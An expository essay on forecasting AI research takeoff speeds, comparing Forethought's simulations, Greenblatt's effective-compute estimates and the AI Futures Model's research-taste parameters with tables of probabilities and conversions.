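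METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about a speedup measured this way: how likely was progress to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027? Forecasters also expressed a threefold speedup in dates by asking whether AI could repeat the progress of 2018 to 2024 in two years. Naming the dates helps because the amount of progress made in a year changes. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in 2024 and most of 2025.

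Forethought treats a year of recent progress as a tenfold rise in effective compute and assumes that half of it came from software. The two halves multiply, so each is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Three years of progress is a thousandfold rise, which would take six years' worth of software improvement at a company with a fixed supply of chips.

Forethought's simulations start when each human researcher can be replaced by 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast. These AIs are only as capable as the people they replace, so they are closer to a superhuman coder (SC) than to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Surveys suggest they would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast, and a simple economic formula gives 15. Forethought used a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easy discoveries. After this initial jump, progress speeds up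 or slows down depending on the returns parameter, r, which starts at a median of 1.2 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

This table shows how often the simulations reach a given amount of progress within a given time. The last column comes from a simpler calculation in which software progress jumps to its new speed and stays there.

| Progress | Time | Forethought's simulations | Constant speed after the jump |
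|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop of AI improving AI hardly changes the answer, though it matters much more for short bursts. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and about 60% of the assumed range for the initial jump lies above six. In the median case, r drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, so progress soon starts to slow again. The one-year figures therefore depend mainly on the initial jump.

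Forethought roughly calculates in a footnote that the median AI 2027 forecast fits ten years of recent progress into 13 months. Forethought's own model gives about a 20% chance of a faster takeoff than that.

### Why there is no fixed exchange rate

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that five years of recent progress means the progress AI would make in another five years if staff and compute kept growing at their usual rates. A year of recent progress is worth more than one human-only year, because staff and compute stay fixed in a human-only year.

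The exchange rate also changes as research goes on. Suppose the research stock has been growing by 20% a year. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule for diminishing returns, the next year's worth of software progress would take a fixed staff one year. The one after that would take 1.2 years because the stock is larger, and the tenth would take more than five years.

If software supplied half of recent progress, each year of overall progress is worth two years of software progress. Here are the human-only equivalents for different growth rates of the research stock:

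| Yearly growth of the stock | 1 year of recent progress | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 human-only years | 7.7 | 57 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 9.9 | 187 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 21 | 6,600 |

Depending on the growth rate, one year of recent progress converts to between 2.1 and 2.5 human-only years, and ten years to between 57 and 6,600. The 118 human-only years between an SC and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in AI 2027 equal about 13 years of recent progress in the first row, 9 in the second and 5 in the third. Forethought's figure of ten is within this range. The first row, where all past research equals ten years of current work, fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess.

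Even these conversions probably understate the human-only years. Software improved as fast as it did partly because researchers had more chips for experiments every year, but the staff in the thought experiment don't get any more chips.

Estimates in years of recent progress, like human-only estimates, must be corrected for any speedup that AI already provides. Greenblatt imagines that AI takes all of 2027 to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, while progress runs at three times its old pace, so the step takes three years of unaccelerated progress. If AI then makes five years of unaccelerated progress in 2028, it crosses 1.7 more gaps of that size, but a forecaster who counted 2027 as one ordinary year would expect it to cross five.

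### How much of recent progress came from software

Newer evidence suggests that software has supplied more than half of AI progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If software and training compute contributed equally to a tenfold annual rise in effective compute, each would grow only 3.2-fold. If training compute still grows 3.2-fold a year, the sixfold estimate implies that effective compute rises 19-fold, with software accounting for 61% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

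In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

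A larger software share makes it easier to compress several years of progress into one. If the share is three-quarters, three years of progress require four years' worth of software improvement instead of six. In the constant-speed calculation, the chance of fitting three years into one rises from 60% to 75%, and the chance for ten years rises from 17% to 32%. The labour uplift a company needs to double its overall pace falls from 7.4 to about 4.7.

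Calendar years may still not have been almost human-only. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company might train its models with modest compute because it used far more on the experiments that made the training efficient. Dividing progress between better software and larger training runs counts those efficiency gains as software, but researchers with a fixed supply of chips might not have found them.

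### Orders of magnitude of effective compute

Forecasters can measure a gap by how much effective compute has to grow, instead of in years. They count this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute would rise by six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

A company could use better algorithms to run more AI researchers, faster ones or abler ones. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold rise could bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability, all at once. Six such steps give roughly this:

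| | When AI takes over the research | After a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 200 times |
| Ability | About the tenth-best human AI researcher | About 6 standard deviations above the best human |
| Copies multiplied by speed | 1 million | 4 billion |

A standard deviation measures how widely people in a profession vary. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Someone at six would be the best across 500 Earths, each with a profession that size, and someone at seven would be the best across 400,000. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit somewhere between seven and nine. The AI researchers in the right-hand column would be at about eleven.

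The figure of 1.2 comes from several rough comparisons. GPT-4 had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times the compute of GPT-3.5 and did about one standard deviation better on exams, with gains from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. In competitive programming, OpenAI's o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one better than o1. Greenblatt gets higher estimates from the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold rise) and from the link between human brain size and IQ (2 to 6). None of this evidence is about research, and Greenblatt says the result has "huge error bars".

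The same numbers can convert the gap between an SAR and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) into years of progress. Greenblatt puts the median employee of an AI company about three standard deviations below its best few researchers. A SIAR is ahead of the best researcher by twice that gap, or six standard deviations, which takes five orders of magnitude of effective compute. That is five years of progress at the recent rate if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or a little over four at Greenblatt's own estimate of 15-fold.

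Effective compute is a poor guide to how useful the extra ability would be. In some fields, being six standard deviations better than the best human might hardly help. It may help more in AI research, but nobody has data from beyond the human range. Epoch AI warns that inputs such as effective compute are only rough proxies for capability, and that forecasters have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much of it an AI would need to match the world's top AI researchers.

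### How far software can go

A gap of ten orders of magnitude matters only if software can improve that much. Forethought estimates the limit by comparing AI with human learning. It guesses that the first AI to automate AI research will take about 10^28 operations to train. A human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years, so the AI would have about four orders of magnitude to go before it learned as efficiently as a person, with a range of two to six. Forethought then lists ways to do better than the brain:

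| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the training on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
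| Better coordination between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought lowered the 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the distance to human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

One critic objected that Forethought had given no argument for many of these ranges, such as why fundamentally better algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the analysis, replied that this item was a catch-all for every other possible improvement and was especially poorly grounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and others to review the results. He agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range, but thought the estimates still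 contained some information.

I think the objection is right about the range but has a limited effect on the forecast for the first year. When Davidson raised the upper limit from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, the chance of making three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose from around 15% to around 25%.

The limit on software progress is a bigger problem for estimates of the last gap. Forethought puts a SIAR about six orders of magnitude beyond the AI at the start of its simulations, and even the lowest limit it assumes allows that much progress. If ASI is another four orders of magnitude beyond that, software reaches its limit before ASI in 40% of the assumed range of limits. Forecasts in human-only years have the same problem, because no number of years is enough if software can't get that good.

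There is little historical evidence. The largest well-supported gain in training efficiency that Forethought cites is about a hundredfold in three years. That figure measures only the drop in compute needed to reach an old level of performance. The gains may have been larger when measured "up", by how much more compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new level.

### Research effort and taste

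In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues stopped guessing human-only gaps for the later milestones. They simulate the research itself, in a loop that runs as follows:

1. Coding labour and chips determine how many experiments a company can run.
2. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
3. Research effort adds to the research stock.
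4. A larger stock makes software more efficient.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
6. More effective compute gives the next AI better taste, as well as better coding skills.

In this loop, the model combines coding labour with chips using an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which puts a ceiling on the gains from coding. But taste multiplies the value of every experiment, and the model doesn't cap those gains until AI gets near the limits of intelligence.

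Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers:

- **m** is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.
- **β** is the number of times the research stock has to double for each doubling of software efficiency.

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, because AI then gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. The condition assumes that chips and coding skill stay fixed and that software is far from its limits.

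With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. To double an AI's taste, researchers have to double software efficiency about four times (1 ÷ 0.248). Each of those doublings requires the research stock to grow by 24% (2^0.315 ≈ 1.24), so the stock has to grow 2.4-fold in total.

Suppose the stock is 10 years of research at the AI's current pace. It has to grow to 24 before taste doubles, which takes 14 years. For the next doubling it has to grow from 24 to 58, which would take 34 years at the original pace. The AI now works twice as fast, so it needs 17 years, about 20% longer than the first doubling took.

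The ratio m/β can stand in for r because the research stock to the power 1/β gives software efficiency, and software efficiency to the power m gives taste. Taste is therefore proportional to the stock to the power m/β, so the earlier formula for successive doubling times applies with m/β in place of r. At the medians, m/β is about 0.79, and each doubling takes about 20% more time than the last. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The team attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

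The simulations vary widely around the median. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of them, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The chance of getting from an SC to ASI as fast as the AI 2027 median is 38%, more than twice that 17%. This is mainly because companies in the newer model keep adding chips, though better coding also helps a little. Growing compute also speeds up many takeoffs that would otherwise be slow, so the newer model gives lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

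The median simulation with Lifland's settings takes about five years to go from full automation of coding to ASI. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a faster takeoff than their model produced, with medians of 2 and 1.5 years respectively. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for predicting when AI would automate coding.

### The same gap in the newer model

The step from SAR to SIAR can also be converted using m and β. In the model, the best researchers have 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. A SIAR's taste is 3.7², or 13.7, times the best human's. That is 3.8 doublings of taste, which at an m of 0.248 require 15 doublings of effective compute, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. The estimate from Greenblatt's numbers was five orders of magnitude.

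This agreement is encouraging, though both estimates extrapolate differences between people far beyond the human range. They differ mainly in how much research it takes to get from an SAR to a SIAR. With a β of 0.315 and no new chips, the research stock has to grow 28-fold, compared with only 2.25-fold in AI 2027. If the stock at the SAR is 15 years, as in AI 2027, the human-only gap is about 400 years instead of 19.

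However, a stock of 15 years doesn't fit this β very well. If software efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, a β of 0.315 implies that the stock has been growing by 44% a year. All past research then equals only 2.3 years of research at the current pace, and the gap is about 60 human-only years. With either stock, Kokotajlo and Lifland's original estimate looks short compared with their later model.

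### What is still a guess

Both m and β are now based on surveys and historical data, while the r in AI 2027 was based on a guess about the first human-only gap. In a survey of 12 people, an extra standard deviation of taste was worth about as much near the top of the range as across the upper half. This supports the assumption that taste grows exponentially with ability, at least among humans.

The assumption is much more doubtful for later milestones. A SIAR would have about 51 times the taste of a median researcher, while the best people in the model have less than four times. Taste comes partly from experience with experiments, so it may go out of date as AI moves research into unfamiliar areas. The model has no separate term for this.

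Other parts of the model have little data behind them, including how good the taste of the first AI that can fully automate coding is, and how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour but a fixed supply of chips. The team's 90% interval for that speed runs from 2 to 201 times the current one. The model also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms.

Small changes in these inputs can reverse the main result. With β at 0.315, raising m by 27% is enough to make successive doublings speed up. When Lifland raised the taste ratio from 3.7 to 4 in August 2026, he also raised the rate at which AI's taste improves. Brendan Halstead published a first set of estimates, and Kokotajlo kept existing ones that were already high. The last two columns below show what these numbers imply if the earlier m of 0.248 came from Lifland's earlier inputs and nothing else changed:

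| Estimates | How fast AI's taste improves | Best researcher's taste compared with the median | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, earlier | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate under Halstead's and Kokotajlo's numbers, though much more gradually than in AI 2027, but it still falls slightly short under Lifland's newer numbers.
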